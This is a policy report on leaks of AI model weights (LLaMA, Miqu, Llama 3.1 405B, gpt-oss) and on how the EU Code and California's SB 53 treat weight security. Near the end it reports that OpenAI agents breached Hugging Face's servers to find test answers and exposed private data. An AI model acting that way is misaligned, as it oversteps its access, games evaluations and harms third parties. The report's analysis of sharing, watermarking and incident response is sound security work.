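The controls in the Code's appendix mostly protect weights on the developer's own systems, but LLaMA and Miqu appear to have leaked from other people's systems. Meta had sent LLaMA to outside researchers and Mistral had given Miqu to customers before the files appeared in public. Neither company has reported a break-in. Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee leaked Miqu, but Meta has never said who leaked LLaMA.

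### How Meta shared LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. They found the largest model competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described. No model then available for download came close to those Google and DeepMind models.

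Meta published the code for running LLaMA but required people to apply for the weights. It offered them under a non-commercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and decided each application separately. About 4,000 outside researchers received access, and Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests.

According to the *LLaMA* instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, applicants filled in a Google form, and those Meta approved received a signed download link by email. A signed link contains a code that proves the owner issued it. The server normally checks the code but not who is using the link, so anyone who obtains the link can download the files until it expires or the owner disables it.

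Little public evidence shows how carefully Meta vetted applicants. The Decoder reported that many Reddit users said they got access without much questioning. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used the anonymous message board 4chan, turned LLaMA into a chatbot and said his copy was a legitimate download. These accounts suggest light vetting, but they are a small, self-selected sample drawn from 4,000 people.

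### A torrent with the leaker's link inside

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, a 4chan user posted a torrent of the LLaMA weights. Everyone who downloads a torrent also sends pieces of the file to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) names the poster as "llamanon" and dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, a day earlier than most accounts do.

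A user then proposed adding the torrent link to the instructions on Meta's GitHub page, as CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes the proposal as mocking the application process. On 4 March another user proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face.

The leaker had also left their own download link in the torrent. In an interview on 6 March, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, explained how he found it, and he posted the transcript under the name shawwn. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the link. It still worked, and he used it to download LLaMA straight from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. At 16 bits per weight, the four models take up about 235 gigabytes,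 which would download in about 18 minutes at that speed.

Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes later, he had copied the files to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing data and changed his download script to use the new copy. He said distributing a model this large would normally cost thousands of dollars in data fees.

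Meta could have made the link less useful to strangers, for example by limiting it to one download or to the applicant's network address. That would have stopped Presser from downloading LLaMA from Meta's servers, but the torrent would have kept spreading.

### What is known about the leaker

Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant rather than a Meta employee, because the torrent contained the kind of link Meta sent to applicants. He also thought Meta could identify the person by comparing that link with the ones it had issued. If Meta did this, it has not published the result.

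An approved applicant is the most likely source of the LLaMA leak, but somebody could also have stolen a researcher's link or email account, or applied under a false name. Meta's statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" fits a false application at least as well as it fits a genuine researcher who broke the terms.

There is better evidence that the files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about whether the leak was authentic or where it came from. The comparison also mattered for security, because people who download a model from strangers can't otherwise tell whether somebody has tampered with it.

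### Takedown requests and a decision to keep sharing

Meta began sending takedown requests on 6 March, and Hugging Face removed the copies Meta named. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice, passed on by Hugging Face's chief executive, that describes one upload as "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". He also warned users not to upload the weights.

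On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta asked GitHub to remove Presser's download script. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) claimed that all or most of other users' copies of the project infringed in the same way, so the next day GitHub applied the request to all 403 projects, including Presser's original. The takedown made LLaMA harder to find but deleted no weights, because the script only downloaded them from elsewhere. The request also relied on copyright, and whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled.

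Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices, and a company spokesperson told Vice that the release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness".

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". The model was still fairly closed to the general public, but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it. Law-abiding researchers also had to follow the licence while others ignored it. Researchers at Stanford University, for instance, fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions but held back the weights of their version, Alpaca, while they discussed it with Meta.

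Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably reduce trust between companies and the academics they shared models with. Researchers who had kept to Meta's terms would then lose access because someone else had broken them.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nine questions and asked for answers by 15 June. Several concerned the security of the weights:

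- how many researchers Meta had approved, and how it had vetted them
- which technical and administrative safeguards it had used to prevent public dissemination
- whether it had assessed the risk that the model would reach people it hadn't approved
- whether it had considered giving researchers an interface or a restricted environment instead
- what it had changed since the leak.

The senators wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely. This is their best point, because Meta had sent complete, working files to thousands of people and had no technical way to stop them from making copies.

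Their comparison with ChatGPT is weaker. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while LLaMA would write it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, but LLaMA was a raw model without that training. Refusal training would have done little to contain the leak, since anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

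Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, defended the release in an interview with VentureBeat. He did not consider the risk unacceptable, because LLaMA was less capable than the largest private models and not dramatically bigger than existing open models. He added that LLaMA's spread had made little difference, because an institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published Falcon, a better model with 40 billion parameters. But Falcon came out nearly three months after the leak, so Meta could not have counted on it when deciding how to share LLaMA.

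Meta does not appear to have published a written reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he told staff at a meeting that week that Meta remained committed to an open, science-based approach to AI research. Later that month, VentureBeat reported that Meta was working on a version of LLaMA for commercial use. Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter, and most companies could use its weights commercially.

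The leak may have made it easier for Meta to justify releasing Llama 2 openly, but Meta was already leaning that way. Touvron and colleagues had trained LLaMA only on publicly available data to keep it "compatible with open-sourcing", and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had long argued for openness. Some people give the leak more credit. One user in *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion, wrote that Llama 2 would not exist without it.

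### What people did with LLaMA

Developers quickly adapted LLaMA to cheaper hardware. On 11 March, Willison wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that no earlier open model had been easy to run at home, useful and open enough to modify all at once. He ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a laptop. Another user ran the largest model on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with at most 80 gigabytes of memory. That model's weights take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits, so the user almost certainly quantised them.

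Some of this work did not depend on the leak, because thousands of people had copies of the weights with Meta's permission. Ortega's chatbot, which users prompted into producing hate speech, ran on an authorized copy, so it shows a risk of sharing the weights at all, not of the leak in particular.

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, warned early on that people should expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The Verge reported that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had responded to such warnings by saying there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models. By June, the senators could cite people who used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, and an Alpaca demo that Stanford took down after it gave false and troubling answers. About spam and cybercrime, they wrote only that such use was "easy to imagine".

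None of these examples is a documented fraud or cyberattack that used a leaked copy. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because a scam email doesn't show which model wrote it and nobody can monitor models on private computers. But the leak did not cause a publicly visible disaster.

### Miqu: a customer's employee and a joke about attribution

Around 28 January 2024, a user called miqudev uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model's page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's, and users guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Some suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, because the company had published models by torrent with little explanation before.

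Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X on 31 January 2024 that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked Miqu, a quantised, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. The company had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. It finished the main training about four months before the leak, on the day in September 2023 when it released its first open model, Mistral 7B.

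A watermark here is a hidden pattern that identifies a model or a particular copy. It did not stop the employee from uploading the model, but if Mistral gave each customer a different watermark, it could have traced the leak by examining the files. Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or whether it had helped to identify the customer, and he did not name the customer or the employee.

Mensch also proposed a change, titled "Might consider attribution", to the description of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mistral appeared to have no plans to get the model removed. The files were still there ten months later.

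Mistral had less reason than Meta to fight the leak. Mensch said the company had made good progress since training Miqu, so the leaked model was an old product, and Mistral depended on the goodwill of the developers who were now downloading it. A takedown would also have achieved little. When one user in *Ethical issue(s)* asked for Miqu's removal out of respect for Mistral, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent.

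News coverage of the leak reported no misuse, but the leak may have cost Mistral money. In early community tests, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, on most tasks, and in some it beat Mistral Medium, which customers could use only through Mistral's interface.

### Building on a quantised copy

Miqu shows how useful quantised weights can be to people who were never supposed to have them. It had about 69 billion parameters, like the Llama 2 model underneath it, so a 16-bit copy would take up about 138 gigabytes. The leaked files were much smaller:

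| Leaked file | Size | Average bits per weight | Share of the 16-bit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 25.5 GB | 3.0 | 18% |
| Middle | 41.4 GB | 4.8 | 30% |
| Largest | 48.8 GB | 5.7 | 35% |

Another user soon converted the weights back into a 16-bit format. This let people use standard tools to fine-tune Miqu and combine it with other models, though it did not restore the precision that quantisation had removed.

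*miqu 1 103b GGUF* is a larger model built from Miqu without any new training. According to its page, the builder took three overlapping 40-layer blocks from the beginning, middle and end of Miqu's 80 layers and stacked them, producing a model with 120 layers and about 103 billion parameters. Other developers fine-tuned Miqu for particular uses. One such version, spuuntries' *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf*, was run about 14,100 times on the hosting service Replicate.

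A developer that shares only quantised copies keeps its best version private, but still gives recipients a model that others can run, alter and build on.

### Why permitted recipients are a weak point

If the most likely account of the LLaMA leak is right, in both cases the developer gave someone a working copy, and that person, or someone with access to their copy, made it public. Neither leaker needed the skills or money of the attackers described in a signatory's Security Goal.

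The risk rises quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each person with a copy independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it. This figure is invented, but it shows the effect of scale:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999^(number of people)

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 4,000 | 98% |

Meta shared LLaMA with about 4,000 researchers. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them would leak it was 33%. Mistral shared Miqu with far fewer organisations, but each of these customers has many employees. If ten customers each have 20 people who can open the files, 200 people could leak them, most of whom the developer has never met.

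Traceable links and watermarks can make each recipient less likely to leak the weights by making punishment more likely. But they deter only recipients who know about them and expect the developer to act, and neither Meta nor Mistral announced any action against a leaker.

### Both models against today's thresholds

Both models would have fallen far below today's compute thresholds for weight security. Training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. Mistral made Miqu by retraining Llama 2 70B, which had already taken about 8.4 × 10^23 operations to train on two trillion tokens.

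| | LLaMA 65B | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23, plus retraining |
| EU threshold of 10^25 | 18 times higher | 12 times higher, before retraining |
| California threshold of 10^26 | About 180 times higher | About 120 times higher, before retraining |
| Developer's revenue over $500 million | Yes | No |

Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 2,048 chips in about 21 days. At the same speed, those chips would have needed more than a year to reach the EU's training-compute threshold and over ten years to reach California's. Mistral has not published how much retraining Miqu received, but reaching the EU threshold would have taken nearly 22 trillion more tokens, about 11 times as many as Meta used for Llama 2.

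The European Commission can designate a less heavily trained model if it matches the most advanced ones. Designation would have been a real possibility for LLaMA in February 2023, when its largest version was competitive with the best models other companies had described. It would not be today for either LLaMA or Miqu, because both are far behind current models.

The Code's exemption for models weaker than an open one would not have helped either company at the time. Before it leaked, LLaMA was stronger than any model the public could download, and Miqu was probably at least as good as the best downloadable model at the time. Both would still have fallen outside the rules because their compute totals were low.

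### If a developer shared a covered model the same way

Suppose a large company trains the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which exceeds both thresholds, and signs the Code. Suppose also that no stronger open model exists. The company then emails download links to 4,000 researchers, as Meta did. The file is one terabyte at 16 bits per parameter, so a recipient with a connection as fast as Presser's could download it in about 76 minutes.

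Most of the Code's security controls would apply until the company sent the files, and would do little afterwards:

| Control | On the developer's systems | Once a recipient has the files |
|---|---|---|
| Register of every copy | Shows where each copy is | Can list the recipient's machine, but not copies made from it |
| Alerts for copying to unmanaged devices | Catch employees who copy the weights | None, because the developer doesn't manage the recipient's devices |
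| Encryption | Protects the files in storage and during delivery | Ends when the recipient decrypts them |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down a thief | None, because the developer has sent the whole file |
| Background checks | Cover employees and contractors with access | Don't cover a university's or customer's staff |
| Red-teaming and security reviews | Find weaknesses | Cover the recipient only if it agrees |

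The required register of every device that stores the weights is the hardest control to reconcile with this kind of sharing. Read literally, the requirement covers all 4,000 researchers' machines. The developer could ask recipients to report where they keep the weights, but it couldn't check their answers.

Every Security Goal must cover two specific groups of attackers, as well as other expected attackers. A recipient who leaks the weights also fits poorly into the two groups, because a recipient already has the files but may not count as an insider. After LLaMA and Miqu, however, a developer that shares complete files could hardly claim that such a leak was unexpected.

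The Code's general duty is broader than its list of controls. As reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, the sixth commitment requires signatories to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases" acceptable, wherever the release begins. A company that sends a model to 4,000 people should assume the model will become public. It could share the model this way only if it had decided the risks of publication were acceptable, and then it would have little reason not to publish. If it shared the model without deciding this, it would most likely breach the commitment even if every control on its own network worked.

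The Code explicitly requires one group of outside recipients, independent evaluators, to have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". Signatories must also take suitable precautions when they give evaluators deeper access to a model. The Code sets no equivalent condition for customers, the group from which Miqu leaked. To meet its Security Goal, a signatory would have to add such a condition itself or give customers access without handing over the files.

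The outcome under California's SB 53 depends on what the developer itself promised. A customer's employee is an "external party", so a framework that doesn't cover recipients leaves out an obvious part of what the law requires it to describe. If the developer promises only that recipients will sign confidentiality agreements, and they all do, a leak does not break that promise, though it would break a promise that no unapproved person will obtain the weights.

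Meta might also argue that the weights were no longer "unreleased" after it sent them to thousands of people. Its wording would have supported this argument, since Touvron and colleagues wrote that they were releasing all their models "to the research community". The argument is much weaker for a model like Miqu, which Mistral gave only to selected customers.

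## Sharing weights before publication, and publishing them

Before publishing its weights, a developer usually gives outside testers and some customers early access, and sends the files to the companies that will host them. Whether the security duties still apply during this period depends on when the weights count as released, which California and the EU word differently.

### What "unreleased" could mean in California

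SB 53 defines "deploy" but not "unreleased". Under its definition, as reproduced by AGORA, a developer deploys a frontier model once it lets even one outsider use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count.

"Unreleased" could mean that the developer has not deployed the model, has not given the files to any outsider, or has not published them. Suppose a developer finishes training in March, sends a copy to an outside evaluator in April, opens an interface to customers in May, and publishes the weights in September.

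| Meaning of "unreleased" | Protection ends in | Event that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Not deployed | May | Customers start using the interface |
| Not given to any outsider | April | The evaluator receives the files |
| Not published | September | Anyone can download the weights |

The act gives some support for reading "unreleased" as "not deployed". The transparency report, which is due by the time a developer deploys a model, must include the model's "release date", which suggests that deploying and releasing are the same event. The legislature also left out the word "proprietary", which appears in the older White House pledge and would clearly have covered a model sold only through an interface.

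But the security paragraph applies "unreleased" to the weights, not the model, and a company that sells access through an interface has released the model without releasing its weights. The legislature used "deploy" elsewhere in the same list and could have used it here. Reading "unreleased" as "not yet deployed" would also end the protection of nearly every commercial model on the day it went on sale, just as the developer copied it to many more machines.

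Reading "unreleased" as "not given to any outsider" works badly for a developer that trains on rented computers. A cloud company holds the weights from the first day, so they would never count as unreleased. The paragraph also covers unauthorised transfers by "external parties", which makes most sense if some outsiders hold the weights legitimately.

"Unreleased" therefore most likely means "not published", and that is the safest reading to plan for. A developer can remove most of the doubt by defining the word in its own framework, which it must then follow.

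### Where the EU duty ends

The Code (Samwald et al.) is clearer, requiring signatories to protect a model until its parameters are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". In the example above, the duty lasts until September. If the developer cancels the release, it has to delete every copy or keep protecting them. Destroying the encryption keys makes encrypted copies unreadable but doesn't affect any forgotten decrypted copies.

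The Code doesn't specify whether a download must be free, anonymous or worldwide to count as public. A sensible test is whether an ordinary member of the public can get the files without the developer first deciding to trust that person.

Many weights can be downloaded only after accepting a licence or applying for access. The European Open Source AI Index notes, for instance, that people who want the Llama 3.1 weights must first sign Meta's own licence. If a website approves everyone who clicks "accept", the weights are public, because anyone can get them, including a thief. If staff read each application and turn some people down, the weights are still private, even if thousands of applicants succeed, as they did with LLaMA. But a few refusals don't make a model private when everyone else can download it and pass it on. One user on a Hugging Face page for a Llama model, for example, complained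 of being denied access in Canada, though almost everybody was approved.

Regional exclusions raise a similar question. A developer could block downloads from the EU and argue that its weights are public because people everywhere else can download them. A regulator could reply that "public" in the Code means the public in the EU. The developer has the better argument, since securing its own copies would no longer keep the model from anyone, including people in the EU, who could get a copy from someone abroad.

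### Four ways to share early

The Code's appendix on evaluations suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks, so outsiders may have access for a month before publication. The developer can choose how much of the model to share.

| Form of access | What a tester or customer can do | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Send inputs and read outputs | Someone steals a login, or trains a copycat model on the outputs |
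| Hosted environment | Run their own code beside the model, inspect its internal values and fine-tune it | The tester's code sends out more than it should |
| Managed hardware | Run the model on their own premises, on a locked machine | Someone with time and physical access breaks the lock |
| Files under contract | Everything the developer can do | Someone copies the files |

An interface is enough for most customers and for many safety tests, including tests of a version without refusals. It gives away very little of the weights, though not always nothing. A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, to give a score for every possible token:

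scores = W × h

If the interface returns the full list of scores, a tester who collects more lists than there are numbers in h can use standard linear algebra to work out W, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. For Llama 3.1 405B, h has 16,384 numbers and W has 128,256 rows, so W holds about 2.1 billion weights, or 0.5% of the model. That is far too little to run the model, and a developer can prevent even this partial recovery by returning only the few highest scores.

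Some tests need a model's internal values as well as its outputs. The Code requires developers to give evaluators access to these values "as appropriate", while taking account of the added security risk. In a hosted environment, evaluators can study the values on the developer's own machines, but exporting them can involve a lot of data. Saving one list of 16,384 numbers from each of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers at 16 bits takes about 4.1 megabytes per token. An evaluator who exports these values for 196,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, sends out as much data as the 810-gigabyte model itself. A limit on outgoing data that is tight enough to stop a thief would therefore also block research that exports this much data. It is better to let evaluators do their analysis inside the environment and take out only the results.

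Managed hardware suits a tester or customer whose data can't leave the building, such as a hospital or a government laboratory. The developer delivers a locked server, or uses confidential computing on the customer's machines, and can require the server to request a decryption key each time it starts. The developer can then end access by refusing the key, without trusting the customer to delete the weights. But requesting the key requires a network connection, which some of the customers who most want this arrangement don't allow.

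Sending the files under contract is the simplest option and by far the weakest. Stability AI did this in June 2023 with SDXL 0.9, a preview of its next image model. The Decoder's *Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion XL 0.9* reported that researchers could request the weights under a non-commercial licence. Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* explicitly covers the weights and can bind a researcher's employer as well as the researcher. The developer can sue if the licence is breached, but the licence doesn't stop anyone from copying the files. A stricter contract could name the people and machines allowed to hold the weights, set a deletion date, and require the recipient to report a loss within a day. These terms mostly help the developer find out about a leak sooner.

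### What watermarks and fingerprints can prove

A developer that sends out files can give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy points to its source. A simple design works like this:

1. For each recipient, the developer generates a secret pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each weight it plans to mark.
2. It raises or lowers those weights by a tiny amount, following the pattern.
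3. If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights and compares what is left with every recipient's pattern.

The strength of a match, measured in standard deviations, is roughly:

match = size of the mark × √(number of marked weights) ÷ typical size of other changes

The "other changes" include rounding errors from quantisation. Suppose each mark is a hundredth of the typical rounding error and the developer marks a million weights. The match is then 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 standard deviations. The chance of an innocent recipient's pattern matching that well is less than one in 10^22, so a false match is practically impossible even with 4,000 recipients. A watermark can therefore survive quantisation, as long as the rounding errors are unrelated to the pattern.

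The mark is easier to remove on purpose than by accident. If two recipients average their copies, each one's mark is halved, which cuts the match in the example to five standard deviations. Heavy retraining changes the weights more and weakens the match further. The developer can respond by marking more weights, and a model with 70 billion weights has many more available to mark.

A model fingerprint identifies a model by its behaviour. For example, the developer might train each copy to answer one nonsense question with a particular odd word. This helps when somebody runs a leaked model behind their own interface and the developer can't examine the files. Fine-tuning may erase the response. The developer should tell its evaluators about the trigger, which would otherwise look like sabotage.

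Both methods can identify a leaked copy but not the person who leaked it. If a thief steals a researcher's laptop, the leaked copy will still carry the researcher's watermark. The evidence is much more convincing if the developer deposited the patterns with somebody independent before the leak, because otherwise the developer could have invented a match afterwards. The Code doesn't require any of this, and mentions watermarks only as one way to trace a model's inputs and outputs once the model is on the market.

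### When early access counts as deployment

Giving a customer the weights before launch most likely counts as deployment under SB 53, because the customer will use the model. The developer would then have to publish its transparency report by the time the customer gets access, even if the public can't download the weights yet. It could still keep its early customers' names secret, but it couldn't stay silent about the model the way Mistral did with Miqu.

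Sharing a model for evaluation doesn't trigger the report, whatever form of access the developer gives. Whether sharing counts as evaluation depends on its "primary purpose". A bank that tries a model for two weeks before buying it is evaluating it in a sense, and the developer could argue that the exception applies. That argument gets weaker once the bank uses the model's answers in real work.

It is less clear whether sending weights to a hosting partner before launch counts as deployment. Nobody uses the model before launch day, but the partner copies the files so that it can serve customers, which is neither development nor evaluation. Read literally, sending them is therefore deployment. A cautious developer could publish the report when it sends the files, or send them encrypted and withhold the key until launch so that the partner can't use them earlier.

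The report may also be out of date by the time the developer publishes the weights. The act requires a report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version, so a developer that has served a model since May may not need a second report to publish the same weights in September. But the May report described a model the developer could still monitor and switch off. Updating the report is safer, partly because the act bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

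### The last days before publication

OpenAI's gpt-oss models were available on over a dozen platforms, including Hugging Face, Cloudflare, Azure and AWS, on the day of their release in August 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*. At least some of these companies must have received the weights beforehand, because they had to make the models run on their own systems. In a launch like this, the weights are on machines the developer doesn't manage, handled by staff it hasn't vetted, shortly before the developer publishes them.

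Partners don't need the real weights long before launch. An 810-gigabyte model takes about 11 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Getting the software to work takes longer, so a developer can send a dummy model weeks ahead, with the right layers and sizes but random weights. Partners can use it to check whether the model fits in memory and how fast it runs. The developer can then send the real files in encrypted form a few days before launch, and the key a few hours before. But this leaves partners only those hours to find errors that show up in the model's answers.

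### Leaks of models about to be published

Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest case of a last-minute leak. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives its release date as 23 July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, published that day, reported that the model had "allegedly" leaked through Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* found that the original repository had disappeared, and suggested that somebody had failed to make it private in time.

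The two accounts give different sizes, almost 820 gigabytes and about 764, but they very likely describe the same files, since 764 gigabytes in the binary units that many computers use equals about 820 in decimal units. At two bytes per weight, the model should take up about 810 gigabytes, so the size also fits a genuine copy with some extra files. The leak was probably real, though this evidence is weaker than a confirmation from Meta would be.

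The leak exposed Meta's model about a day before publication. Under today's rules, that would still matter to a signatory of the Code, because the model was over the EU threshold and not yet published. The exemption for weaker models wouldn't have applied, since Epoch AI ranks the model second among the 67 it tracked at the time, behind a closed model from Anthropic. The AI Office would probably care more about the cause than the lost day, because the same mistake could expose the next model a month early.

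The evidence that SDXL 0.9 leaked is much weaker than Mistral's confirmation of the Miqu leak. Stability AI made research weights available when it announced the model, and promised an open release in mid-July 2023. Forum users reported in early July that copies were circulating by torrent, which is plausible given how many researchers could apply for access. SDXL 0.9 could run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, so anyone who got a copy could use it straight away. Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, so any early copies gave people a slightly older version a few weeks sooner.

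The gpt-oss leak seems to have involved information about the models, not the weights. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* reported that, days before the release, developers found a configuration file and repositories with names such as "gpt-oss-120b" on accounts that included OpenAI staff. The repositories were then deleted. A configuration file lists details such as the number of layers but contains no weights, so SB 53's security paragraph doesn't cover it. OpenAI took the episode lightly enough to include in *Introducing gpt-oss* an example prompt asking the model to look up leaked details about itself.

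All three models were days or weeks from publication, so the harm was small. The gpt-oss case also shows that setting up a download page early can reveal a planned release even when the weights do not leak.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach reached private repositories

Developers can prepare a release in a private repository on Hugging Face and make it public on launch day. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026 in an attack that lasted until 13 July, so developers with unpublished weights there had reason to worry.

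The breach reached private data, but the published accounts don't report any access to unreleased model weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Private storage therefore failed to protect at least some customer files.

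Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the lack of bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, explains that the agents were looking for test answers, so a thief with the same access who wanted weights might have taken them.

A private setting controls who can open a repository, but the files are still on somebody else's servers. A developer can reduce the risk by uploading the weights shortly before launch or keeping them encrypted until then. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens after the breach. Doing so protects the integrity of the weights as well as their secrecy, because anyone holding a token with write permission can replace a model's files.

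### Checking that the published file is the assessed one

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but a developer shouldn't have to depend on its host to know that. It can check for itself with the hashes described earlier:

1. After the last safety test, compute a hash of every file in the version it tested.
2. Put the hashes in one list and sign the list with a private key kept away from the upload system.
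3. After publishing, download the files from the public page, as a user would, and compare their hashes with the list.
4. Publish the signed list, and the public key that verifies it, somewhere other than the download page.

The signature matters because an intruder who can swap the model file can also swap a hash printed beside it, but can't sign a new list of hashes without the private key. Hashing an 810-gigabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes about 13.5 minutes.

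Checking file sizes is not enough to detect tampering, because someone can alter the weights without adding any, which leaves the size unchanged. It does catch broken downloads. One Hugging Face user, for example, got an error because a file that should have been 4.8 gigabytes had arrived at 1.3.

Conversion is the main complication. If the developer tests a 16-bit model and publishes a four-bit version, every hash changes even though nobody has tampered with the weights. If the conversion software always produces the same output from the same input, the developer can have two people run the conversion separately and check that their files are identical. The developer should also repeat the most important safety tests on the converted version, because rounding can change how a model behaves. Watermarking causes a similar problem, because an evaluator who tests a watermarked copy is testing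 a slightly different file from the one the public gets.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to put a hash of the model weights in its transparency report, but including one would let anyone check that the risk assessment covers the file they downloaded.

### What stays private after publication

Publishing a model ends the Code's duty only for the published version. The developer's servers will usually still hold several related models, and the Code's exemption for weaker models affects each differently.

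| What the developer keeps | Compared with the published version | Does the Code still require security? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions saved during training | Usually weaker | Usually not |
| A version without safeguards | About equal | Yes |
| A version tuned for biology or hacking | Stronger in that field | Yes, on the risk-based reading |
| A larger model that taught the published one | Usually stronger | Usually yes |
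| The successor in training | Weaker at first, then stronger | Yes, once it is no longer weaker |

A signatory that publishes its best model therefore no longer has to secure most of its weaker ones. Strictly, it must still protect the version of its best model without safeguards, because the exemption covers only inferior models and that version is equal to the published one. Protecting it has little practical benefit, since anyone can train the refusals out of the published weights, though a leak would save them the work. California has no exemption for weaker models, so a large frontier developer's security description should cover everything in the table that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

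The gpt-oss release left OpenAI with several unreleased models. TechRepublic reported that OpenAI fine-tuned versions of the gpt-oss models to be harmful and found that they didn't reach its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had good reason to publish that result and keep those versions private. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training by large-scale distillation, which implies at least one teacher model. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property private.

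Developers build some models only for internal use, including the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off its own researchers' access, according to Forlini.

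## What to do after an unplanned release

A developer that finds its unpublished weights online needs to confirm which version is out, trace the copy, decide whom to tell, try to get the files removed, reassess the risk and decide whether to publish officially, in roughly that order. The steps overlap because the EU Code can require a report within five days.

### Confirming which version is out

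A supposed leak may be fake or incomplete. On the Hugging Face page *numbat*, the anonymous user burner22 claims to have a partly trained Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters. The page describes 772 weight files totalling about 7.72 terabytes but lists only the first, and nobody can run a model from 0.1% of its weights. The total size is about right for that many parameters stored at four bits each, but this is poor evidence of a leak because anyone can calculate a plausible size.

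The model's developer can check a leaked file much faster than outsiders can. If the file has the same hash as one in the developer's register, it is a genuine copy. If the weights have been quantised, the hash will differ, and the developer has to compare the weights directly. It can do this by calculating the correlation between one table of weights in the leaked file and the same table in each saved version. For unrelated models, the correlation is close to zero. For a four-bit copy made with the block scheme described at the start, it is about 0.996, because the variance of the rounding errors is less than 1% of the variance of the weights. The saved version with the highest correlation is the likely source.

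The developer should do this on an isolated machine. The numbat page, for instance, offers a loading method that runs code supplied by the uploader.

Which version was released affects every later step. An early training version may be weaker than models anyone can already download, while a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests could be more dangerous than the one the developer meant to publish.

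### Tracing the copy and closing the route

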